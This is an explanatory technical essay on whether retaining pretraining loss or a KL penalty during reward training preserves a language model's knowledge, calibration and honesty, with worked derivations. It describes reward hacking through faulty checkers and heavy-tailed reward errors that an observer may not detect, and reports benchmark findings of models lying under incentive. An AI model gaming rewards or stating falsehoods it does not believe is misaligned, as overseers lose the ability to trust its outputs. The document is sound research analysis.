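# Does keeping a predictive objective during reward training preserve honesty and calibration?

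## Prediction, reward training and the four things at stake

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, usually trillions of tokens of it. Developers then train it to produce outputs that score well, as judged by human preferences or by a program that checks the answer. During this later stage, they often keep some form of the predictive objective, by mixing in ordinary text or by penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

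It is an open question whether this protects four things: the model's knowledge, the match between its confidence and its accuracy, the agreement between its statements and what it internally represents as true, and its resistance to earning its score in ways the designers did not intend. There is some reason to worry about the second. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. In those plots, the model's confidence tracked its accuracy closely after pretraining and much less closely after reinforcement learning.

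### From predicting text to earning reward

Take the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The right answer is Canberra, and a common wrong answer is Sydney. In pretraining, the model is trained on sentences that begin "The capital of Australia is", rather than being asked the question. Training adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Log loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, measures the error. Suppose seven in ten such sentences continue with "Canberra" and three with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61 (in natural logarithms). Raising Canberra to 0.9 increases the average loss to 0.76, because the loss on the three Sydney sentences rises sharply, and lowering it to 0.5 increases the average loss to 0.69. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies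 in the text, which include people's mistakes.

A model with only this training is a base model. Here, "predictive objective" covers any training that raises the probability of what actually comes next, in text or in an environment. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out that pretraining reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality, so a base model cannot tell a preferred output from a poor one. Given the Australia question, it might well continue with a second quiz question.

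Supervised fine-tuning deals with that by training the model on demonstrations written by people, such as the question followed by "The capital of Australia is Canberra". This changes the data but keeps the same log loss. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations in turning OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model.

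In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several answers to the Australia question and people mark which they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a person prefers the higher-scoring one, so a two-point lead means a person prefers that answer about 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure does not reward the model for matching frequencies. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) observes that it encourages the model to put its probability on the most preferred answer.

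Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the name *Tulu 3* (2024) gave its final training stage, replaces the reward model with a program. The program compares the final answer with "Canberra" and returns 1 or 0. Developers use RLVR mainly for mathematics and code, where a program can check answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best policy for any test-taker if "I don't know" scores zero. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. They mostly discuss benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies when the grade is a training reward. "Reward training" here means both RLHF and RLVR.

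### Three ways to keep a model predicting

Ouyang and colleagues wrote down an objective that contains two of the three methods in common use. In slightly simplified notation, training maximizes

$$
J(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pre}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(z)\right]
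$$

The model in training has parameters φ and assigns probabilities π_φ. Each prompt x comes from the set D of reward-training prompts, the model samples a response y, and r(x, y) is the reward for that response. The reference model π_ref is a frozen earlier copy, and the logarithm compares the probabilities that the two models give the same response. In the last term, z is a piece of text from the pretraining data D_pre, and log π_φ(z) is its log-likelihood, the negative of its log loss. The symbol 𝔼 denotes an average. The developer chooses β and γ, which set the weights of the reference comparison and the text prediction relative to the reward.

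The term with γ is the pretraining mix, which several papers call PTX. Ouyang and colleagues added it because reward training had made the model worse at some standard language tasks, a decline they call an "alignment tax".

The term with β is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of that log-ratio over the model's own responses. Suppose the reference gave some strange answer one time in a thousand and the model now gives it half the time. The log-ratio is about 6.2, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.62 from the answer's reward. Stiennon and colleagues used the term to keep the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rationale that a model maximizing a learned reward alone may exploit the reward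 model's errors. In practice, training applies the score once, at the end of the response, and the penalty at each token.

A KL penalty is weaker than continued training on prediction. It keeps the model close to an earlier predictor, but only on the responses the model samples to the reward-training prompts, and it adds no new text. If the reference model assigns high probability to Sydney as the capital of Australia, the penalty discourages the model from moving away from that error. The reference is often not the base model; for InstructGPT, it was the model after supervised fine-tuning. A pretraining mix continues to train the model to predict what people wrote, but on text other than the reward-training prompts and responses. It improves the model's continuation of an encyclopedia article about Australia, and it affects the answer to a user's question about Australia only to the extent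 that the same parameters produce both.

The two terms also penalize different changes. Suppose the reference gives Canberra a probability of 0.7 and Sydney 0.3, and reward training raises Canberra to nearly 1. The KL divergence is then about 0.36, which at β = 0.1 reduces the reward by less than 0.04. Log loss on text in which "Sydney" sometimes follows would grow without limit as its probability approached zero. A KL penalty of ordinary size therefore only mildly discourages overconfidence, in which the model drops alternatives, and more strongly discourages outputs that the reference hardly ever gave.

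The third method applies to agents, which are models that issue commands and read the results. Suppose a model searches a folder of documents for "capital of Australia" and the computer returns a line of text. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) explains that in standard agent training, this text becomes context for the next command but contributes nothing to the loss. Their method adds the log loss on the returned tokens to the reward loss, with a weight λ of 0.05. The targets are real outcomes, as in a pretraining mix, but they result from the model's own actions in the same episodes that earn reward.

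Not every method in this family trains calibrated prediction. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) also train the acting network to predict the next observation, but they replace log loss with one minus the probability of the actual token, and they stop training on a token once its probability passes a threshold. They do so because observations contain random strings and product names that are not worth learning. This loss no longer favours matching the frequencies of outcomes. Without the threshold, a model would do best by putting all its probability on the most likely outcome. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) uses next-state prediction as a warm-up before training the policy, not alongside the reward.

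Developers can also set both β and γ to zero. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work omits the KL penalty, and the ECHO experiments leave it out by default.

### Knowledge, truthfulness, honesty and reward hacking

Internal knowledge is what the network represents, whether or not it appears in its answers. Truthfulness is whether a statement matches the world, and honesty is whether it matches what the model internally represents as true. Reward hacking is earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

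A question about the capital of Australia shows how these differ. Suppose the network represents Canberra as the capital, a user insists on Sydney, and raters have rewarded agreeable answers. If the model answers "Sydney", it still has the knowledge, but its answer is neither honest nor truthful. A model that learned the error from its training text and answers "Sydney" is honest but wrong. A third model answers "Canberra, 99% certain" and gives the same 99% for every question of this difficulty, but gets only seven in ten right. It is badly calibrated, even though most of its answers are true. Now suppose a checking program only looks for the string "Canberra" in the output, and a model answers every geography question with a list of all the world's capitals. This model is reward hacking, even if every item in the list is true. It could also be well calibrated about whether the trick will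 work.

Honesty is the hardest of these to measure because it requires some access to what the model represents. Ouyang and colleagues said they could not infer their model's beliefs, so they measured truthfulness instead. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) offer a partial solution in *The MASK Benchmark*. They ask a model about a fact three times in neutral terms, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the model's belief. They then give the model a motive to state something else, such as by asking it to write a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the belief, but do not count evasive answers. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of cases.

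The benchmark infers belief from behaviour, which is a limitation for studying reward training in particular. If training taught a model to give the same false answer under neutral questioning too, the benchmark would record a mistaken belief rather than a lie, even if the network still represented the truth internally.

Many papers on reward training report results on TruthfulQA, a different benchmark that some readers take for a test of honesty. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote its 817 questions, which some people would answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and finance. They tested candidate questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it reliably got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 similar questions without testing them. The questions target what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that are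 likely under the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer about glass. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions and a human participant on 94%.

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false. "No comment" therefore passes, even from a model that is concealing an answer it knows, so Lin and colleagues score informativeness separately. In the multiple-choice version, the score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true reference answers. Neither version compares answers with the model's beliefs, so the model that sincerely learned the wrong capital would fail a question of this type.

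TruthfulQA is designed to catch errors that models learn from prediction itself. The better a model predicts text full of superstitions about mirrors, the more probability it gives to those superstitions. In 2021, larger models did worse on the benchmark, although Ren and colleagues report that still larger ones have since reversed the trend. If adding pretraining text during reward training lowered a TruthfulQA score, that could simply mean that the predictive term was working as intended.

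### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers it gives with confidence p are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) stress in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a population of answers and is separate from accuracy. For example, a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

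The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), whose standard form appears in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). One sorts the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps with weights equal to each group's share of the answers:

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|
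$$

where N is the number of answers, M the number of bins, and |B_m| the number of answers in bin m. Let a model answer ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.15, and the model is overconfident in both groups. A second model that gives the same ten answers, six of them right, with a confidence of 0.6 every time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. The Brier score and AUROC both show the difference. The Brier score, the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.225 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, where lower is better. AUROC, the probability that a right answer has higher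 confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half, is 0.71 for the first model and 0.5, or chance level, for the second. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, which papers seldom justify. A low ECE after reward training is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model's confidence still separates its good answers from its bad ones.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the sources of a confidence score into three families. Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Agreement among samples is the share of repeated attempts that give the same answer, so if seven of ten attempts produce Canberra, the confidence is 0.7. Tian and colleagues used ten samples this way because the companies behind several models did not release token probabilities. Sampling also counts "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" as the same answer,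 whereas the probability of one exact wording excludes other wordings. Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense add behaviour such as hedging and refusal, which is what users mostly see.

These measures can disagree widely. For GPT-4 on trivia questions, Tian and colleagues found an ECE of 0.078 when they measured confidence by agreement among samples and 0.024 when they used the model's stated confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence did worse than token probability on questions in African languages (0.561 against 0.429), with no real difference in English.

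Even a single kind of confidence depends on how one measures it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of 20 model-dataset combinations, the change reversed whether token or stated confidence had the lower ECE. Comparing a model before and after reward training therefore requires measuring the same kind of confidence in the same way both times, which is awkward because base models and chat models ordinarily receive different prompts.

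Log loss acts directly on token probabilities, whereas stated confidence is text the model generates. A model learns to write "90%" after an answer from training demonstrations that include such phrases and from the rewards that follow them. Mixing pretraining data into reward training could therefore keep token probabilities calibrated on ordinary text while the model still wrote "99%" after every answer.

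## What the mathematics says a retained predictive term preserves

Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and nothing in the wording separates the two cases. The model must then give A the same probability, P(A), every time, and a calibrated model would give 0.60. Each of the usual training objectives has an exact optimum here, so one can calculate how far each optimum is from 0.60.

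### Log loss and expected reward on an uncertain question

If the training text always records the right answer, the average log loss is −0.6 log P(A) − 0.4 log(1 − P(A)). This is smallest when 0.6/P(A) = 0.4/(1 − P(A)), which gives P(A) = 0.60.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model's confidence in the meaning of its answers matches its accuracy exactly when no remapping of that confidence, such as lowering every 70% to 60%, would reduce its log loss. Applying the theorem to real models is partly conjecture. It assumes that pretraining has already made every improvement that is easy to learn, and that the model can predict, before its first token, how likely it is to end up at each answer. The second assumption is plausible for trivia but doubtful for long calculations. In their tests, base models were well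 calibrated when they answered directly but poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

Now suppose a program gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is 0.6 P(A) + 0.4(1 − P(A)), or 0.4 + 0.2 P(A). This rises steadily with P(A) rather than peaking at 0.60, so the optimum is P(A) = 1, where the expected reward per question is 0.60, compared with 0.52 at P(A) = 0.60. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that even a flawless reward and perfect exploration would not prevent this collapse onto the highest-reward output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure to the expected-reward objective itself, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove.

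The problem comes from how the objective averages success. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called MaxRL, which maximizes the logarithm of the success rate on each question. In the worked case, that objective is 0.6 log P(A) + 0.4 log(1 − P(A)), the log loss with its sign reversed, and the optimum returns to 0.60. According to the paper, both methods fit the model to its own successful outputs, but the standard method gives more weight to questions on which the model already succeeds. A model that starts at 0.60 and fits those weighted successes exactly would move to 0.69 after one round, 0.77 after two and 0.99 after ten. But MaxRL has to estimate success rates from a limited number of attempts, and with one attempt per question it reduces to the standard method.

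### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let V(y) be the expected reward of answer y, here 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With a KL penalty, training maximizes

$$
\sum_y \pi(y)\,V(y)\;-\;\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}
$$

subject to the probabilities summing to one. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero, with a multiplier λ for that constraint, gives V(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0. Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants into Z gives

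$$
\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{V(y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{V(y)}{\beta}\right)
$$

If the reference model is perfectly calibrated, the odds of A against B start at 1.5, and the optimal policy under the penalty multiplies them by exp(0.2/β). P(A) is then about 0.65 for β = 1 and 0.92 for β = 0.1. In the second case, measuring confidence by agreement among repeated samples would give about 92% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time.

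*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves the same formula and concludes that the model cannot collapse, because every answer the reference allows keeps a probability above zero. This guarantee is weak, since at β = 0.01 the probability of B is only about one in 700 million.

In this idealized two-answer case, the distortion still preserves the ranking of questions by confidence, even though it ruins calibration. At β = 0.1, an original confidence of 50% stays at 50%, 55% rises to 77%, and 70% rises to 99%. In practice, the top of the scale becomes too compressed to use, since ten samples cannot separate 99% from 99.9%. These results also assume that the reward is right on average, and KL penalties can fail in worse ways when it is not.

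### A log-loss term on the same questions

Suppose the developer drops the KL penalty and adds log loss on text that records the answers to these same questions, with weight γ. Training now maximizes 0.4 + 0.2 P(A) + γ[0.6 log P(A) + 0.4 log(1 − P(A))]. The optimum satisfies

$$
P(A)-0.6=\frac{0.2\,P(A)\,\bigl(1-P(A)\bigr)}{\gamma}
$$

which gives about 0.65 at γ = 1 and 0.85 at γ = 0.1.

| Weight (β or γ) | P(A) with KL penalty | P(A) with log loss on the same questions |
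|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.647 | 0.646 |
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 0.852 |
| 0.01 | above 0.99999999 | 0.981 |

At a weight of 1, the KL penalty and the log-loss term give almost the same result, but they separate as the weight shrinks. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for each. Under the KL penalty, the optimum depends exponentially on reward. Under the log-loss term, an answer's original probability is multiplied by γ/(λ − V(y)), where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that the second formula gives lower-reward answers at most their original probability times the weight, divided by the gap in reward. For B, this bound is 2γ, or 0.02 at γ = 0.01, and the exact figure is 0.019. The paper uses the bound to argue that this kind of term also fails to prevent collapse, which is fair when the weight is small. But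 B's share shrinks roughly in proportion to γ under the log-loss term, whereas it shrinks exponentially in 1/β under the KL penalty.

The figure of 0.60 also comes from different sources in the two methods, from recorded outcomes in log loss and from the reference model in the KL penalty. If the reference model were overconfident, with P(A) = 0.90, a KL penalty with β = 1 would yield 0.92, while log loss on the recorded answers would still yield 0.65.

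### Forward and reverse KL

The KL divergence between two distributions depends on their order, and this literature names the two orders forward and reverse. Forward KL averages the log-ratio over the data or the reference model's outputs, and reverse KL averages it over the outputs of the model in training. Song and colleagues note that log loss on a fixed body of text differs from the forward KL between text and model only by a constant. Pretraining therefore minimizes a forward KL, while the usual penalty in reward training is a reverse KL.

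*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) states that forward KL penalizes a model "for assigning too little probability to regions supported by the reference policy". The Canberra example showed that reverse KL does little to stop a model from dropping alternatives. In the worked case, the penalty for dropping B entirely is 0.05 at β = 0.1, less than the 0.08 of extra reward the model gains.

In reward training, the reward, the reference and the weight jointly determine the optimum. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual intuition, that reverse KL makes a model settle on a few favoured outputs and forward KL makes it cover them all, does not simply carry over to this setting. The paper finds that with a weak penalty, both directions tend to favour concentrated distributions. The bottom row of the table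 is consistent with this, since 0.981 is also far from 0.60.

Forward KL limits accuracy on questions with a knowable answer. Suppose the model can recognize a question, the reference gives the right answer a probability of 0.60, and the reward is 1 for that answer and 0 for any other. With a weight of 0.1, a forward KL to the reference holds the probability of the right answer at 0.96, while a reverse KL lets it reach 0.99997. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that forward KL always leaves such a gap, because it diverges as the probability of a correct answer approaches 0 or 1. This may be why *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* got better results on mathematics with reverse KL, though that paper's explanation is that forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful. Log loss on text that records the right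 answer would not create this gap, because its target probability for that answer is 1.

### What happens to answers with equal rewards

Under both formulas, an answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that depends only on its reward. Two answers with the same reward therefore keep the odds relative to each other that they had in the reference model or, with a log-loss term, in the text. If a grader gives "Canberra" and "probably Canberra" the same reward, the ratio of hedged to plain answers at the optimum is the same as in the reference model.

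The same rule applies to exploits. Suppose the reference model assigns probability 0.30 to a right answer, 0.10 to a wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts, and 0.60 to answers the checker rejects. As β falls towards zero, the accepted answers keep their three-to-one ratio while their total probability rises to 1, so the right answer approaches 75% and the exploit 25%. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes reward training at this optimum as a filter that leaves the share of exploits among accepted answers unchanged. The exploit still becomes two and a half times as common overall, because the rejected answers are gone.

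Real training differs from the filter because models learn by small gradient steps, often with little or no KL penalty, and these steps favour whichever of two equally rewarded answers is already more probable. Sharing parameters across questions also has an effect. Li and colleagues measured it in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, trained on 64 multiplication questions. For each question, the checker accepted one designated wrong answer as well as the correct one. Before reward training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Afterwards, 2.5% were wrong when each question had its own accepted wrong answer, and 16.0% when all 64 had the same one, although the ten runs with the same wrong answer ranged from 2% to 56%. When they gave each question separate parameters, the number of questions sharing the wrong answer no longer affected the result.

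A pretraining mix affects the rewarded questions only through shared parameters. If no parameters were shared, reward would drive P(A) to 1 however large γ was. To first order, a training step on an encyclopedia article changes log P(A) in proportion to the inner product of the gradients of the article's log-likelihood and log P(A), which can be positive, zero or negative. Li and colleagues apply a known expression of this kind to rewards on other questions, and 13% of the couplings they measured between questions in their starting models were negative. The 0.85 in the table therefore applies only to text about the rewarded questions themselves. For ordinary pretraining text, the theory doesn't determine the size of the effect or guarantee its direction.

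### The KL penalty as Bayesian updating

The KL-regularized optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a posterior is proportional to a prior times a likelihood. Korbak and colleagues interpret the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence from the reward r, and training as approximating the posterior. They argue that this explains why penalized models stay fluent and varied, and they suggest that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

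If training really were Bayesian updating about the world, a change in confidence would not be a concern, because new evidence should change confidence. Their appendix shows that the Bayesian reading requires the reward to be the logarithm of a probability, which in their example is the probability that a text is inoffensive. The posterior is then the distribution of text given that it is inoffensive.

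We can apply this to the worked case by replacing "inoffensive" with "correct". The rewards become log 0.6 and log 0.4, and with β = 1 the posterior odds are 0.36 to 0.16, so P(A) is 0.69. The Bayesian inference is correct, but 0.69 is the share of A among the reference model's sampled answers once the wrong ones are discarded. The chance that A is right on a new question is still 60%.

A reward counts as evidence about truth only if the difference in reward between two answers, divided by β, equals the log-likelihood ratio of some observation that the reference has not already taken into account. Suppose an instrument reports the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right, and it reports A for one particular question. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds of A should rise from 1.5 to 6, and P(A) to 0.86. A reward difference of β log 4 on that question would produce this update,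 and the new confidence would be calibrated. The original case has no such observation. The average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 repeat frequencies already in the reference, so using them as rewards counts those frequencies twice. At β = 0.1, this shifts the odds as much as evidence that is 7.4 times as likely under A as under B.

Common rewards do not obviously pass this test. A program that gives a reward of 1 or 0 multiplies the odds of an accepted answer over a rejected one by exp(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1, as though the check almost never erred. With a reward model trained on human preferences, a two-point lead multiplies the odds by 7.4 at β = 1 and by nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. A higher score is evidence about truth only to the extent that people prefer true answers, and for reasons not already reflected in the reference model. Korbak and colleagues cite two preference datasets in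 which annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. They also concede that their reading offers little guidance on choosing settings, which include β.

### Guessing and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues give a shorter argument than Nakkiran and colleagues for the calibration of base models. They consider the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a common factor s, and rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The slope of the log loss at s = 1 has the same size as the gap between the probability the model gives the set and the set's true frequency. If the gap is not zero, some other value of s would reduce the loss, so training tends to close the gap. They acknowledge that a small gap is a weaker result than a low ECE, because it concerns a single threshold.

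Their main theorem shows that this calibration leads to errors. Writing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognizing one, and a model with a small gap must make errors at about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. For facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, the error rate is at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a base model should invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it states, even when the training text contains no mistakes. A model can avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but then its output no longer matches the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, therefore write that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated".

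Calibration here means calibration against the distribution of text. A model that declines to guess obscure birthdays can still be right 90% of the time when it expresses 90% confidence. But retaining a predictive term does conflict with declining to guess, because log loss on text full of confidently stated birthdays favours stating birthdays confidently.

The KL-regularized optimum also shows how strongly right-or-wrong grading favours guessing over "I don't know". Suppose the reference's replies to the worked questions are 50% "I don't know", 30% A and 20% B. The share of "I don't know" falls to 37% at the optimum with β = 1, and to 0.4% with β = 0.1. A log-loss term with γ = 0.1, on text with the same mixture of replies, would keep it at about 8%.

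Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks add to the pressure because developers use benchmark scores to select models, data and methods. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors. They propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. A penalty of three points per wrong answer would give A an expected score of −0.6 and make abstention the best reply. Rewards built from scoring rules go further and give credit for accurate probabilities.

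### Common falsehoods

The argument so far assumes that the text records the right answer. Real text often doesn't, and minimizing log loss fits the model to the text, errors included. *Innovation* (2026) makes this explicit for the framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the argument about birthdays builds. In that framework, a fact is any statement that the source of documents can produce. A model trained on Wikipedia therefore hallucinates only when it says something absent from Wikipedia, not when it repeats an error from it. Kalai and colleagues list such copied errors separately, as "garbage in, garbage out", and note that later training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

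Suppose A is still right 60% of the time, but 70% of writers say B. A model that predicts this text perfectly has P(A) = 0.30. If a reliable program rewards right answers while the developer keeps log loss on the text, the optimal P(A) is 0.35 at γ = 1 and 0.71 at γ = 0.1. The weaker predictive term leaves the model closer to the true probability of 0.60.

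## Formal limits of anchoring a rewarded model to a predictor

The worked cases so far assumed a reward that is right on average, but learned rewards are not, which is largely why developers add a KL penalty. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations still used this penalty as of 2026. Two theoretical results show how the penalty can fail, one when the reward has rare but enormous errors and the other when the reference model only approximates the people it learned from.

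### Rewards with rare, enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) splits the reward U for a response into its true value V and an error X. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The result depends on how often the reference model's responses receive extreme rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

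The proof constructs a policy that raises the total probability of responses scoring above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and keeps the relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. The high-scoring responses average more than t, so they contribute at least c to the mean reward. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is roughly (c/t) log(c/(tq)), where q is the reference model's probability of exceeding t. When the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the mean reward can be arbitrarily high even when the KL divergence is arbitrarily small.

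Kwa and colleagues plot an example in which rewards follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed bell curve, and the policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t^0.8. The table shows three cases, with KL in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Mean reward | KL | Largest possible gain in true value |
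|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5% | 3.8 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹² | 0.063% | 9.5 | 0.012 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.0016% | 24 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The last column assumes that true value is normally distributed over the reference model's responses with a standard deviation of 1. A KL divergence of d can then raise the mean true value by at most √(2d). Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that if true value is light-tailed, its mean returns to the reference level as the divergence goes to zero. The reward can therefore grow without limit while the responses become no better than the reference model's.

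This part of the argument does not require the error to be independent of true value. It applies to language models because each step appends a token and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The policy in the bottom row departs from the reference in about one response in 63,000. The companion post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that an observer who sees only the outputs may not be able to tell the two policies apart. A calibration test on a few thousand questions would not distinguish them either. A policy that fails this way keeps the reference model's knowledge and calibration while gaming its reward.

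### How likely the heavy-tailed failure is

Kwa and colleagues do not think it is the most likely result of ordinary RLHF. They scored 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found that the scores were approximately normal. They also searched for token strings with unusually high scores. The best string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it cannot exclude a heavier tail further out.

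With a fixed β and heavy-tailed errors, the objective has no maximum, and they expect reward and KL to grow together, which could still improve true value. They consider the failure more likely when the developer caps the KL or adjusts β to hold it at a target. Once the KL reaches that cap or target, the model can gain more reward most efficiently by making its rare exploits more extreme and letting ordinary quality slip. According to the companion post, heavy tails are likely mainly in open-ended tasks, such as trading for profit, or when a model can persuade a rater to write down an enormous number.

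The theorem also doesn't show that training would find these policies. In the bottom row, the rewarded responses have a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁸ under the reference. A model that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never encounter them unless training on less extreme responses gradually made them more likely.

Even light-tailed error can make a reward unsafe to optimize if the error depends on true value. When the error X is light-tailed and independent of true value V, the optimum under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each response's probability by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), so the error does not weaken the pressure towards value. Kwa and colleagues prove that true value then rises without limit as β falls, provided it has no upper bound. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the error is zero except on responses within one standard deviation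 of average true value, where it is normal with mean zero and twice the spread of true value. The reward is unbiased at every level of true value, yet selecting for ever higher scores mostly finds responses from this middle range with large positive errors, and their true value never exceeds one standard deviation above average. Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why RLHF over-optimizes rewards that look light-tailed.

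### Bounded rewards and the Rényi penalty

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward for each response. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL divergence of d can raise the mean reward by at most √(d/2), by Pinsker's inequality. For the divergence in the bottom row, this limit is 0.015. RLVR rewards of 1 or 0 are already bounded in this way.

The bound has to apply to the reward for each response. Kwa and colleagues show that bounding the average reward instead makes the problem worse, because there is soon little reward left to gain and the policy does best by reducing its KL divergence to zero, which also eliminates any gain in true value. Bounding can also distort the task. For example, a trading agent with clipped profits has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

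A bounded reward does not prevent ordinary exploits either. Suppose the reference model produces an exploit once in a million responses, and the exploit earns a reward of 1 while every other response earns 0. The KL-regularized optimum gives the exploit a probability of about 2% at β = 0.1 and almost 100% at β = 0.01.

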